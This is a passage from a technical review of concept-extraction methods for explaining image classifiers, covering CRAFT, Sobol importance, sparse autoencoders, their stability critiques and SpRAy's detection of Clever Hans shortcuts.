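The user can repeat this to build a hierarchy of concepts for the class. Choosing one layer for the whole explanation then matters less, but someone still has to decide which concepts are unclear and how far back through the layers to go.

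The second factorisation can draw on any part of the crops, not only the part that produced the original concept. If the strongest crops for a parachute concept all include sky, a sub-concept may show sky even though sky did not contribute to the parachute concept's score. A sub-concept is therefore best understood as something that recurs in those crops, whether or not it is part of the original concept.

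### Measuring importance by weakening concepts at random

TCAV ranks concepts by gradients, which are noisy in deep networks and describe only very small changes. Fel and colleagues instead weaken all the concepts by random amounts and observe the output. Each concept i has a mask Mᵢ, a random number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its coefficient. A mask of 0 removes the concept, and a mask of 1 leaves it as it was. The output is

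Y = h((U ⊙ M)Vᵀ)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and h is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, a measure from the field of sensitivity analysis:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance of the output when only Mᵢ varies and every other mask is fixed, averaged over many settings of the other masks. The denominator is the variance when all the masks vary together. The index is thus the share of the output's variance that involves concept i, either alone or in combination with other concepts.

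With a linear head, one can work out the index by hand. Suppose three concepts contribute 3, 1 and 0 points to a logit. The output is then

Y = b + 3M₁ + 1M₂ + 0M₃

A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, and multiplying it by 3 multiplies the variance by 9. The three terms have variances of 9/12, 1/12 and 0, which add to 10/12. Dividing each by this total gives indices of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

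If the first concept contributed −3 instead of 3, its variance would still be 9/12 and its index still 0.9, so the index does not show whether a concept supports the label or counts against it. The index also exaggerates differences, since a contribution three times as large produces an index nine times as large. For a linear head, the contributions that ICE reports keep both the sign and the proportions, and they take less work to compute.

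Sobol indices are more useful at earlier layers, where concepts can interact. If the output is M₁ × M₂, for example, each concept matters only when the other is present, and each index is 4/7, or about 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction's share of the variance, which is 1/7. Measuring only each concept's separate effect would give 3/7 and miss the interaction.

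### A heatmap for each concept

Averaging over the grid removes a concept's location. ICE keeps the location, but only on a coarse grid. Fel and colleagues recover the location by calculating how much each pixel affects the concept's coefficient. Existing heatmap methods can do this when applied to the coefficient instead of the logit.

Many of these methods need gradients, but a coefficient is found by a search, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. The researchers get the gradients by implicit differentiation. The result of the search must satisfy certain conditions, however it was reached. After a tiny change in the activations, the new result must satisfy them too, which determines how the coefficient must have changed.

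With only one concept v and a positive coefficient u, the condition is

v · (a − uv) = 0

which means that the remaining error contains nothing more of the concept. If the activations change by da, the coefficient must change by du = (v · da) / (v · v). Take the first patch in the table, with a = (4, 2, 0) and v = (2, 1, 0). The coefficient is 10/5 = 2. Raising the muzzle activation by 1 changes it by 2/5, and indeed the coefficient for (5, 2, 0) is 12/5, or 2.4.

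The general case works in the same way. If F = 0 collects all the conditions on U and V, including those that keep them non-negative, then

change in the solution = −(∂₁F)⁻¹ ∂₂F × change in A

where ∂₁F and ∂₂F are the derivatives of F with respect to the solution and to A. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the result from the activations to the pixels. Simply inverting the matrix V would be quicker, but it would ignore the ban on negative numbers.

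The result is one map for the engine of the chain saw, another for the jeans, and so on. Each map has the weaknesses of the heatmap method used to make it, which was GradCAM in the researchers' main examples.

### Why the astronaut became a shovel

A photograph of an astronaut that a ResNet50 labelled "shovel" shows how these steps work together. ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include astronauts, so the network had no correct label to choose, but that does not explain why it chose "shovel".

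CRAFT collects the images that the network labels "shovel", factorises their crops and expresses the new photograph in terms of the resulting concepts. For each of the two most influential concepts, it shows the crops from other "shovel" images that express it best, and a heatmap of where the concept appears in the photograph. From these crops, Fel and colleagues named the concepts "dirt" and "ski pants". They suspect that the training images included no astronaut's trousers.

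The explanation is plausible, but the concept names are still guesses. The network may be responding to thick folds of fabric, or to legs against a pale ground. One could test the explanation by changing the trousers or the ground in the photograph and checking whether the label changes.

### Can people predict the network better?

A good explanation should help people predict what a network will do with new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, built a benchmark around this idea and used it to test six heatmap methods with 1,150 people. Each participant went through three rounds. In every round they studied five images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without any explanations. The score is

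utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

averaged over the three rounds. A score above 1 means that the explanations helped. Hiding them during the test prevents people from simply reading the answer off the explanation. It also means that participants gain nothing from merely finding an explanation convincing, which was a concern in HIVE.

The benchmark has three scenarios, each with two possible answers:

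- Husky or wolf: the network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the predictions shown were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help.
- Leaves: the network distinguished two plant families that people cannot tell apart by the shape of the leaf.
- Foxes: a ResNet50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half of the predictions shown were wrong.

Three heatmap methods were significantly better than no explanation for the husky and wolf photographs, and three for the leaves, but none for the foxes. Tests of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would be useful, but Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the regions they highlighted looked more alike in the two classes. They suspected that people needed to know what the network detected in those regions, not just which regions it used.

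According to Fel's *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), the disappointing results suggested two possible remedies: training networks to reason more like people, or finding explanations that reveal more than location. CRAFT was an attempt at the second. Fel and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark, along with ACE and a version of CRAFT that showed example crops without heatmaps.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
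|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Best of the six heatmap methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The first result is convincing. People who had studied CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted the network's answers for huskies and wolves 94% of the time, compared with 82% for GradCAM, the best heatmap, and 62% without explanations. The crops alone were only slightly better than GradCAM, so most of the lead came from combining them with the heatmaps. However, a reliance on snow is about the simplest shortcut a network can have, and the researchers knew about it in advance.

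For the leaves, CRAFT's users were right 86.1% of the time, against 85.0% for users of the best heatmap method. Each condition had about 30 participants with 21 answers each, so chance alone could easily produce this difference. CRAFT helped compared with no explanation, but there is no good evidence that it helped more than a heatmap.

The foxes are the most informative case because CRAFT should, in theory, help there by supplying what the heatmaps supposedly lacked. Yet people using CRAFT were right 52% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no explanations. Either the concepts did not capture how this network distinguishes the two foxes, or people could not turn them into a rule from 15 examples. The concepts may even have misled people, since all three concept-based conditions scored below the 60% baseline.

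The comparisons also have a design weakness. The figures for the heatmaps and the baseline are identical in both papers, so the groups that used ACE and CRAFT must have taken part later. Differences between the earlier and later participants could have affected the scores, although they are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for huskies and wolves.

### Do sub-concepts look more coherent?

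Fel and colleagues tested the recursive step with 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who do not. In an intruder test, participants saw five crops from one class and looked for the one that came from a different concept, which guessing would find 20% of the time.

| Group | Concepts | Sub-concepts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70.2% | 74.8% | 0.18 |
| Lay people | 61.1% | 67.0% | 0.043 |

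Sub-concepts did slightly better in both groups, but only one difference was significant at the 5% level, and only just. With two groups tested, this is weak evidence that splitting a concept makes it more coherent. All four figures are far below the 99% that Ghorbani and colleagues measured for ACE's concepts. The two studies used different images, and ACE isolates a segment from its surroundings, while a rectangular crop often contains several things.

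In a second test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two groups of images suited it better. About 75% of the choices in each group of participants favoured the sub-concept (p < 0.001). This is not very surprising, because a smaller group that the algorithm has selected for similarity will usually resemble its members more closely than the larger group they came from. The result confirms that sub-concepts are narrower, but it does not show whether the network treats them as separate.

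### Does the ranking match the network?

Fel and colleagues tested the Sobol ranking by removing concepts from the rebuilt activations, most important first, and measuring how quickly the logit fell. They also started with no concepts and added them in the same order, measuring how quickly the logit rose. On 100,000 ImageNet images, with five repetitions, the logit fell faster in the first test and rose faster in the second with the Sobol ranking than with TCAV's. The same held when they replaced NMF with other factorisations.

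The experiment is large enough to leave no doubt that the difference is real, but the test favours Sobol indices because it resembles how they are computed. The index measures how the output changes as a concept's coefficient is reduced towards zero, and the test measures the change when the coefficient is set to zero. Colin and colleagues had already noted this problem with deletion tests for heatmaps, which give better scores to methods that use the same baseline internally. TCAV is also a weak competitor just before a linear head, because its scores there can only be 0 or 1, which leaves many concepts tied.

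Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether because setting a coefficient to zero may not remove every trace of a concept and may disturb others. It can also create activations that no real photograph would produce, and a network's response to those may reveal little about how it handles photographs. This criticism also applies to the Sobol index, because the random masks create the same kind of artificial activations.

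Fel and colleagues also tested whether the concepts depend on what the network has learned, by running CRAFT on a ResNet-50 with random weights. The concepts for "chain saw" then grouped crops mainly by colour, and concepts for engines and blades no longer appeared. CRAFT therefore meets a minimum requirement, since an explanation that stayed the same would have been worthless.

All of these rankings describe the output that the network computes from the rebuilt activations, which may differ from its original output. *FACE* measured the difference using images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, so any wrong label had to come from the reconstruction. For the class "train" in COCO, another photo collection, the activations that CRAFT rebuilt led to the correct label only 40% of the time, so an explanation of those activations cannot be a good account of why the network recognises trains.

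On ImageNet, the same study measured how closely each method rebuilt the activations and how much the predicted probabilities changed. The second column gives that change as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

| Method | Error in the activations | Change in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |

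The order is exactly reversed. ICE rebuilt the activations best and changed the predictions most, because plain NMF favours the largest variations in the activations. With its penalty for changed predictions, FACE minimises

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UVᵀ))

where the second term compares the class probabilities before and after the reconstruction, and λ determines how much that comparison counts.

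The extra term can change the explanation. For one network's "rabbit" class, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first. FACE's explanation is closer to the network's predictions, but *FACE* did not test whether people understand its concepts as well as those from plain NMF.

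## 2023–2026: Concept extraction as dictionary learning

ACE sorts image segments into clusters, while ICE and CRAFT split a table of activations into two smaller ones. Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed that all three solve versions of dictionary learning, the older mathematical problem of describing many data points as combinations of a few reusable patterns. Researchers can therefore compare the methods on the same measures and prove results about them. Sparse autoencoders, which can find thousands of concepts at once, also solve a version of this problem.

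### One problem with four sets of rules

Each method starts from a table of activations A, with one row per image or image region, and looks for coefficients U and concepts V that minimise

‖A − UVᵀ‖²

The methods differ in what they allow U and V to contain:

- K-means (ACE): each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so every region belongs to exactly one concept.
- PCA: the concepts have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, while the coefficients can have either sign.
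- NMF (ICE and CRAFT): neither U nor V contains negative numbers.
- Sparse autoencoder: a neural network computes U from A, and each row of U has at most K entries that are not zero.

Suppose three regions have activations (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), so the third is a mixture of the other two.

| Activations | K-means, two centroids | NMF, two concepts | PCA, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 of the first | 2.83 |
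| (0, 4) | (1, 3) | 4 of the second | −2.83 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 3) | 2 of each | 0 |

K-means has to group the mixture with one of the pure regions and describes both by their average, (1, 3). NMF reconstructs all three regions exactly from the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1). PCA subtracts the average activation, (2, 2), which leaves (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (0, 0), and reconstructs these exactly from the single direction (0.71, −0.71). PCA therefore needs fewer concepts than NMF, but its direction means "more of the first pattern and less of the second", so the mixture gets a coefficient of zero although it contains both patterns.

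PCA can also miss what the images of a class have in common, because it captures only the variation between them. If every photograph of a dog shows its head, the head adds little to that variation.

### Comparing the methods

Fel, Boutin and colleagues applied PCA, k-means and NMF to the last layer of a ResNet-50 for ten ImageNet classes. They used 16,000 images per class, presumably including many crops, since no class has more than 1,300 training photographs. Lower values are better in every row except the second.

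| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero | 0 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Difference in overall distribution | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from real activations | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

To measure instability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, paired the most similar ones and calculated how much the directions in each pair differed. The last two rows compare the rebuilt activations with the originals, first as a whole and then one by one. K-means does well on the last measure because it replaces each activation with the centre of a real cluster.

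They recommend NMF as a compromise because it rebuilds the activations almost as well as PCA and is nearly as stable as k-means. They found the same on the two other networks they tested. But NMF is not the sole best method on any of the five measures, so the recommendation depends on how much weight one gives to each. None of the measures involves the classifier's head, so they do not show whether the rebuilt activations lead to the same predictions.

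### Importance as attribution in concept space

Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that heatmap methods, which score pixels, also work on concept coefficients. One feeds the rebuilt activations uVᵀ through the rest of the network and examines how the logit depends on each entry of u. The gradient in TCAV and the Sobol index in CRAFT are two examples, and the researchers derived seven more from existing heatmap methods. Four of them turn out to be especially useful:

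- Gradient-times-input multiplies each coefficient by the gradient of the logit with respect to it.
- Integrated gradients multiplies the coefficient by the average gradient along a path from zero to the actual coefficients.
- Occlusion sets the coefficient to zero and records how far the logit falls.
- RISE weakens the coefficients at random many times and averages the logit over the trials that leave this one intact.

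In the layer before a linear head, each concept adds its coefficient times a fixed weight to the logit. Suppose concept A has weight 7 and coefficient 0.1, concept B has weight 1 and coefficient 2, and the bias is −1. A contributes 0.7 and B contributes 2, so the logit is 1.7. The gradient alone ranks A first, by 7 to 1, although removing B would lower the logit more. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and occlusion rank the concepts by their contributions, so they put B first. RISE gives the same order, with a score of −1 + 0.7 + 2/2 = 0.7 for A and −1 + 2 + 0.7/2 = 1.35 for B.

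The researchers prove that these four methods are optimal at the last layer in deletion and insertion tests like those for CRAFT's ranking. No other order makes the logit fall faster as concepts are removed or rise faster as they are added. The proof uses matroids, a class of structures in which always taking the best next item gives the best overall set. This works here because the contributions add up, so the best three concepts to remove are the three with the largest contributions. The Sobol index, which ignores signs, gives the same order as long as no contribution is negative.

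The theorem holds for any V, even one filled with random directions, so this optimality is not evidence that the concepts are good. It also applies to the logit computed from the rebuilt activations, which can differ from the network's original logit. Importance is calculated for one class at a time, so a concept that raises every class's logit equally can rank high without affecting any label. The theorem does not apply at earlier layers, where concepts can interact.

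Because these methods score each image separately, researchers can also group a class's images by the concept that mattered most in each.

### Sparse autoencoders in vision

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to interpret language models and then applied them to image encoders. For an activation vector a, the usual form is

u = σ(W(a − b)), a ≈ uVᵀ + b

Here W is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset, and σ sets most coefficients to zero. In the TopK version, σ keeps only the K largest. Training adjusts W, V and b to reduce the reconstruction error.

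NMF searches for the coefficients of every new image, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes them in one step and can learn from small batches of data, which makes much larger image collections practical. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on all 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs, which give more than 250 million latent patches in DINOv2, a vision transformer. With 2,000 concepts, a TopK autoencoder explained 89.5% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, compared with 67.4% and 55.5% for two variants of NMF.

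The dictionary can also contain more concepts than there are channels. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have channels by giving the concepts overlapping directions.

Unlike CRAFT's 25 concepts for "chain saw", these concepts belong to no particular class. DINOv2 learned from images without labels and has no class logits. A dictionary for DINOv2 describes what the encoder can represent. Using it to explain a class requires adding a classification head and measuring how important each concept is to that class.

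A larger dictionary also leaves more ways to divide up the same activations. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list three known problems:

- Splitting: several narrow concepts divide up one broader concept.
- Absorption: a general concept stays inactive in cases that a more specialised one covers.
- Composition: two patterns that often occur together merge into one concept.

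Composition can happen with the three regions from the earlier example. NMF described (2, 2) as a mixture of two concepts. A sparse autoencoder with K = 1 and three concepts could instead learn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), giving the mixture its own concept. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them.

### Archetypal autoencoders

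If several dictionaries fit equally well, two training runs may find different ones. To measure this, Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained the same autoencoder four times on the same data with different random seeds. They matched the concepts from two runs one to one so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible, then averaged the similarities of the pairs. The average was 0.542 for TopK on DINOv2. They interpret this as roughly half of the concepts reappearing and half being new, but the average would be the same if every concept were only moderately similar to its partner.

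Their remedy requires every concept to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. For the activations (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), the hull is the line segment from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The concept (3, 1) is allowed because it equals 0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4), but PCA's direction (0.71, −0.71) lies outside the hull.

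Averaging over hundreds of millions of patches would be impractical, so the researchers first reduce them to 32,000 k-means centroids. The relaxed version of the method then sets

Vᵀ = WC + Λ

In this formula, C holds the centroids and the rows of W hold the weights of the averages (this W is not the autoencoder's encoder matrix). Each row of Λ is a correction of length at most δ, which lets a concept lie slightly outside the hull.

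| Method, on DINOv2 | Variance explained | Stability | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| Standard autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

By these figures, the archetypal version is as stable as the NMF variants and reconstructs activations as well as TopK. Among 16,000 concepts for DINOv2, the researchers found one that responds to the shadows of dogs and another that responds to barbers but not their clients.

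They also tested how closely the concepts match the directions that a classifier's head uses. For each class, they measured the similarity between the class's weight vector and the closest concept, then averaged over classes. With 32,000 concepts on a ResNet, the average was 0.31 for TopK and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal version. A higher similarity makes it more likely that the concepts affect the logits, but it doesn't always help explain a class. A dictionary that contained the weight vector for "rabbit" would score perfectly for that class but would explain only that the image looks like a rabbit.

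### Where the stability comes from

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the stability to how training starts. The archetypal method uses the same centroids in every run and starts each concept at one of them, so two runs have identical concepts before training. Two ordinary TopK runs start with unrelated random directions. Agreement between archetypal runs after training may therefore only mean that training did not move the concepts far. They distinguish such agreement from stabilisation, in which runs with different starting points converge.

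To separate the two explanations, they gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same k-means initialization. The table shows the distance between two runs, defined as one minus the average similarity of their matched concepts. The vision test uses DINOv2 patches from photographs of rabbits, and the language test uses Pythia-160m, a small language model.

| Training | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained |
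|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary autoencoder was the most stable of the three once it was initialized with k-means. The archetypal constraint was not needed for stability, and runs that used it differed more from one another. A second ablation ran the archetypal code with the constraint switched off and gave results identical to the ordinary autoencoder's. This is not independent evidence, because without the constraint the two programs perform the same calculation.

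The researchers also gave the archetypal version a random start, but only on the language model. The distance between two runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens (pieces of text), compared with a final distance of 0.17 for ordinary TopK. The constraint did not help the runs converge and seems to have slowed their convergence.

Their other objection concerns cosine similarity, which depends on angles measured from zero. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves them pointing in opposite directions. For DINOv2, this centring reduced the average similarity between k-means centroids from 0.298 to about zero. *Archetypal SAE* states that its activations were standardised, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. The published figures may come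 from other scripts. In any case, a background similarity of 0.3 could not by itself produce a stability of 0.927, and the ablations used centred data, so the shared start is the more important objection.

The critique is based on tests of only one image class and one layer of one language model, with no search over training settings. The archetypal method might do better at full scale. But the original comparison cannot show that the constraint caused the stability, because the archetypal runs also shared a starting point, unlike the TopK runs. Fel, Lubana and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

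Starting from the same point is still useful in practice, because two people who analyse the same network will get similar concepts. But fixing the random choices makes any procedure repeatable, so this repeatability is not evidence that the concepts reflect how the network works.

Even a perfectly stable dictionary may not give stable explanations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the data equally well while activating different concepts. For example, with the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), one encoder could describe (2, 2) as two units of each of the first two concepts, and another as 2.83 units of the third. The difference between the two sets of coefficients, (2, 2, −2.83), rebuilds to (0, 0).

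Nelson and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that, for any two observed descriptions, every combination of the concepts in them has roughly the same length as its list of coefficients. They prove that the coefficients are then nearly unique, given enough data and enough variety in which concepts occur together. Their autoencoder is more stable than TopK and has a lower reconstruction error, but it allows negative coefficients, which are harder to read as the presence of a pattern.

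### Tests with known concepts

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real network, so researchers use stability as a substitute. They can instead plant concepts and check whether a method finds them.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues built 12 collections of collages, each showing four objects from a set of 9 to 20, such as different gems. They gave each method as many concepts as there were objects in the set, then, for each object, found the concept that best indicated whether it was present. On DINOv2, the strict archetypal version was right 94.8% of the time, TopK 81.4% and k-means 76.8%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The archetypal version's lead is still large, and the critique of its stability does not address that lead.

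Artificial activations allow a more direct check because researchers choose the true directions themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) planted 3,200 directions in 100-channel activations, with about 20 active at a time. Three types of autoencoder explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) planted more than 16,000 directions, some of which tend to occur together or form hierarchies. One type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true ones.

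*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this benchmark to check whether common quality scores reflect how well a method recovers the true concepts. The benchmark's artificial activations imitate those of language models, so the results may not carry over to images. The results do show that a method can reconstruct activations well without finding the right concepts.

Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit one property of a bird photograph, such as turning a solid belly into a striped one, and removed failed edits by hand. For a second collection, they removed all objects of one kind from realistic images of everyday scenes. When a belly changes from solid to striped, a concept that stands for stripes should become active, and a concept for solid colour should switch off.

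To find out which concepts stand for stripes, they compared the concepts' activity with human labels on ordinary photographs. Up to three concepts could represent one label. Suppose that one concept is active for half of the striped bellies, another for the other half, and neither for anything else. Each has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 score (a combined measure of the two) of 0.67. Together they reach 1. The score for the edits is

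(change in the added property's concepts) − (change in the removed property's concepts)

For the belly, a perfect response would score 1 − (−1) = 2. This score fell to almost zero for untrained autoencoders, as it should. One existing measure of interpretability gave trained and untrained autoencoders nearly the same score, and another gave the untrained ones higher scores.

The researchers tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 concepts. For TopK on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 concepts, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a concept that happens to correlate with a label. The researchers recommend moderate sizes, although one other type of autoencoder stayed fairly steady on the birds.

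These tests score autoencoders only on concepts that people have already named. An autoencoder that discovered a shortcut such as JPEG compression would not score higher for it, although users most need to see this kind of concept. The tests also measure what a concept responds to, not whether it affects a class.

### Which images, and how many concepts?

The images used to find or define the concepts also affect the explanation. Besides comparing concept vectors, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested two other methods that use labelled concepts. One explains a scene-recognition network by predicting its output from the objects labelled in each photograph. The most important concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the photographs came from the ADE20k collection, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal.

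The other method names individual channels after the objects that activate them. Of 123 channels, 60 received very different names when the two collections were used. One was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. The network was the same each time, so the differences came from the photographs and their labels. The researchers recommend using images similar to the network's training data.

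Concept discovery methods do not need labels, but they can only find patterns that occur in the images they are given. The instability figures for PCA, k-means and NMF come from comparing subsets of the same image collection, so they do not show how much the concepts would change with a different collection.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many labelled concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they supposedly explain. On a scale where higher means easier to learn, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3, while "toilet" scored 39.9 and "shower" 18.8. These scores make it doubtful that the network recognises the toilet first and infers the bathroom from it.

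They then asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and to predict the network's answer from four options.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| 10 example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

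Adding more concepts made explanations take longer to check and did not improve the predictions. Even eight concepts were barely more useful than example photographs. When participants could choose the length of the explanation, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. The researchers therefore recommend no more than 32. This limit is based mainly on what people prefer, since their ability to recognise the concepts was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts.

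A sparse autoencoder can reach this limit with a single image. Klotz and colleagues usually allowed 32 active concepts per image, and different images of a class can activate different concepts. Explaining the whole class therefore requires selecting a few of them, which again requires a measure of importance.

### What completeness guarantees cover

The framework that Kůr and colleagues published in September 2026 joins two limits mentioned earlier into one chain:

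completeness error ≤ output error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The output error comes from using the rebuilt activations, and the completeness error is the error that would remain with the best possible new head. L measures how strongly the original head can magnify a change in its input. If the reconstruction is perfect, all three errors are zero for any head.

If the reconstruction and the head are both linear apart from constant offsets, the three ways of scoring concepts mentioned for ICE agree, and the scores differ from the original logit only by the output error.

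Without linearity, the scores can disagree. Suppose that the output is u₁ × u₂ and both coefficients are 1, so the output is 1. Adding either concept alone to an empty description changes nothing, so the scores sum to 0. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, so those scores sum to 2, and gradient-times-input gives 2 as well. For such cases, the researchers prove a limit on the gap between the sum of the scores and the output for the rebuilt activations:

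gap ≤ M × √(average of ‖u‖⁴)

where M measures how quickly the gradient can change. In the example, M is 1 and ‖u‖² is 2, so the limit is 2, while the actual gap is 1. The result requires a smooth function, so it does not cover every network.

The researchers tested the error limits on a ResNet-50 with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. They extracted the concepts with k-means, PCA, NMF, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder. Just before the last layer, the output error was 25–27% of its limit, because most reconstruction errors lay in directions that barely affect the head's output. Fitting a new head to the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the original head was already close to the best they could find. With the nonlinear decoder, the limit on the scores' total error was roughly 250 to 700 times the actual error, too loose to be useful in practice.

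These numerical guarantees don't show that the concepts are meaningful. Treating each of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels as a concept would give a perfect reconstruction without making the channels any easier to understand. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of concepts must be evaluated separately.

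## 2019–2026: Different strategies within one class

Most concept-discovery methods produce one ranking of concepts for each class, which can hide a cue that the classifier relies on in only some photographs. Suppose a photographer's tag adds 5 points to the logit for "horse" in a fifth of the photographs, and the horse's head adds 2 points in all of them. On average, the head contributes 2 points and the tag 1, so the head ranks first, even though the classifier relies mainly on the tag in the photographs that have one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to sort the images of a class by the cues the classifier relies on. They call each way of recognising the class a strategy.

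### Grouping the heatmaps of a class

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that does not use a deep network. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses accurately. However, about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag. For some of these, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was strongest on the tag, while the network's was strongest on the horse and rider.

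The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Gautam and colleagues later adapted for prototypes as PRP. Both methods pass a unit's relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, a unit with a relevance of 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2.

To test the finding, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures. This greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

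Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so they developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to group them:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for each image of the class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Apply spectral clustering, which measures how similar the heatmaps are to one another and groups those with strong links.
4. Use the eigenvalues, a list of numbers from the clustering, to judge how clearly the groups separate. If there were four groups with no similarity between them, the first four eigenvalues would be 0 and the fifth would be larger. A person then inspects the groups.

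For "horse", the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps formed four groups: a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares where the evidence is, and shrinking upright and wide pictures to one format puts the tag in different places. Comparing locations could also lead SpRAy to merge two different cues that both occur in the lower left corner.

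SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded non-square images at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

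They call such behaviour a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger collections by plotting an intermediate result of the clustering as a two-dimensional map, where a person can look for groups.

### Grouping images by their top concept

Fel, Boutin and colleagues group images by concepts instead of heatmaps, so each group also indicates what the network responded to. They use NMF at the last layer and integrated gradients to give each image an importance score for each concept.

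Their strategic cluster graph places images with similar lists close together and colours each image by its most important concept. Two numbers describe each concept:

prevalence = share of images in which the concept is the most important

reliability = classification accuracy on those images

For "lemon", the concepts appear to be peel texture, a wedge shape, a pile of round yellow objects, and green objects hanging on a tree. Peel texture is the most important concept in 90% of the images. The pile of yellow objects has a reliability of only 40%, so the network misclassifies most of the images in which this concept ranks first.

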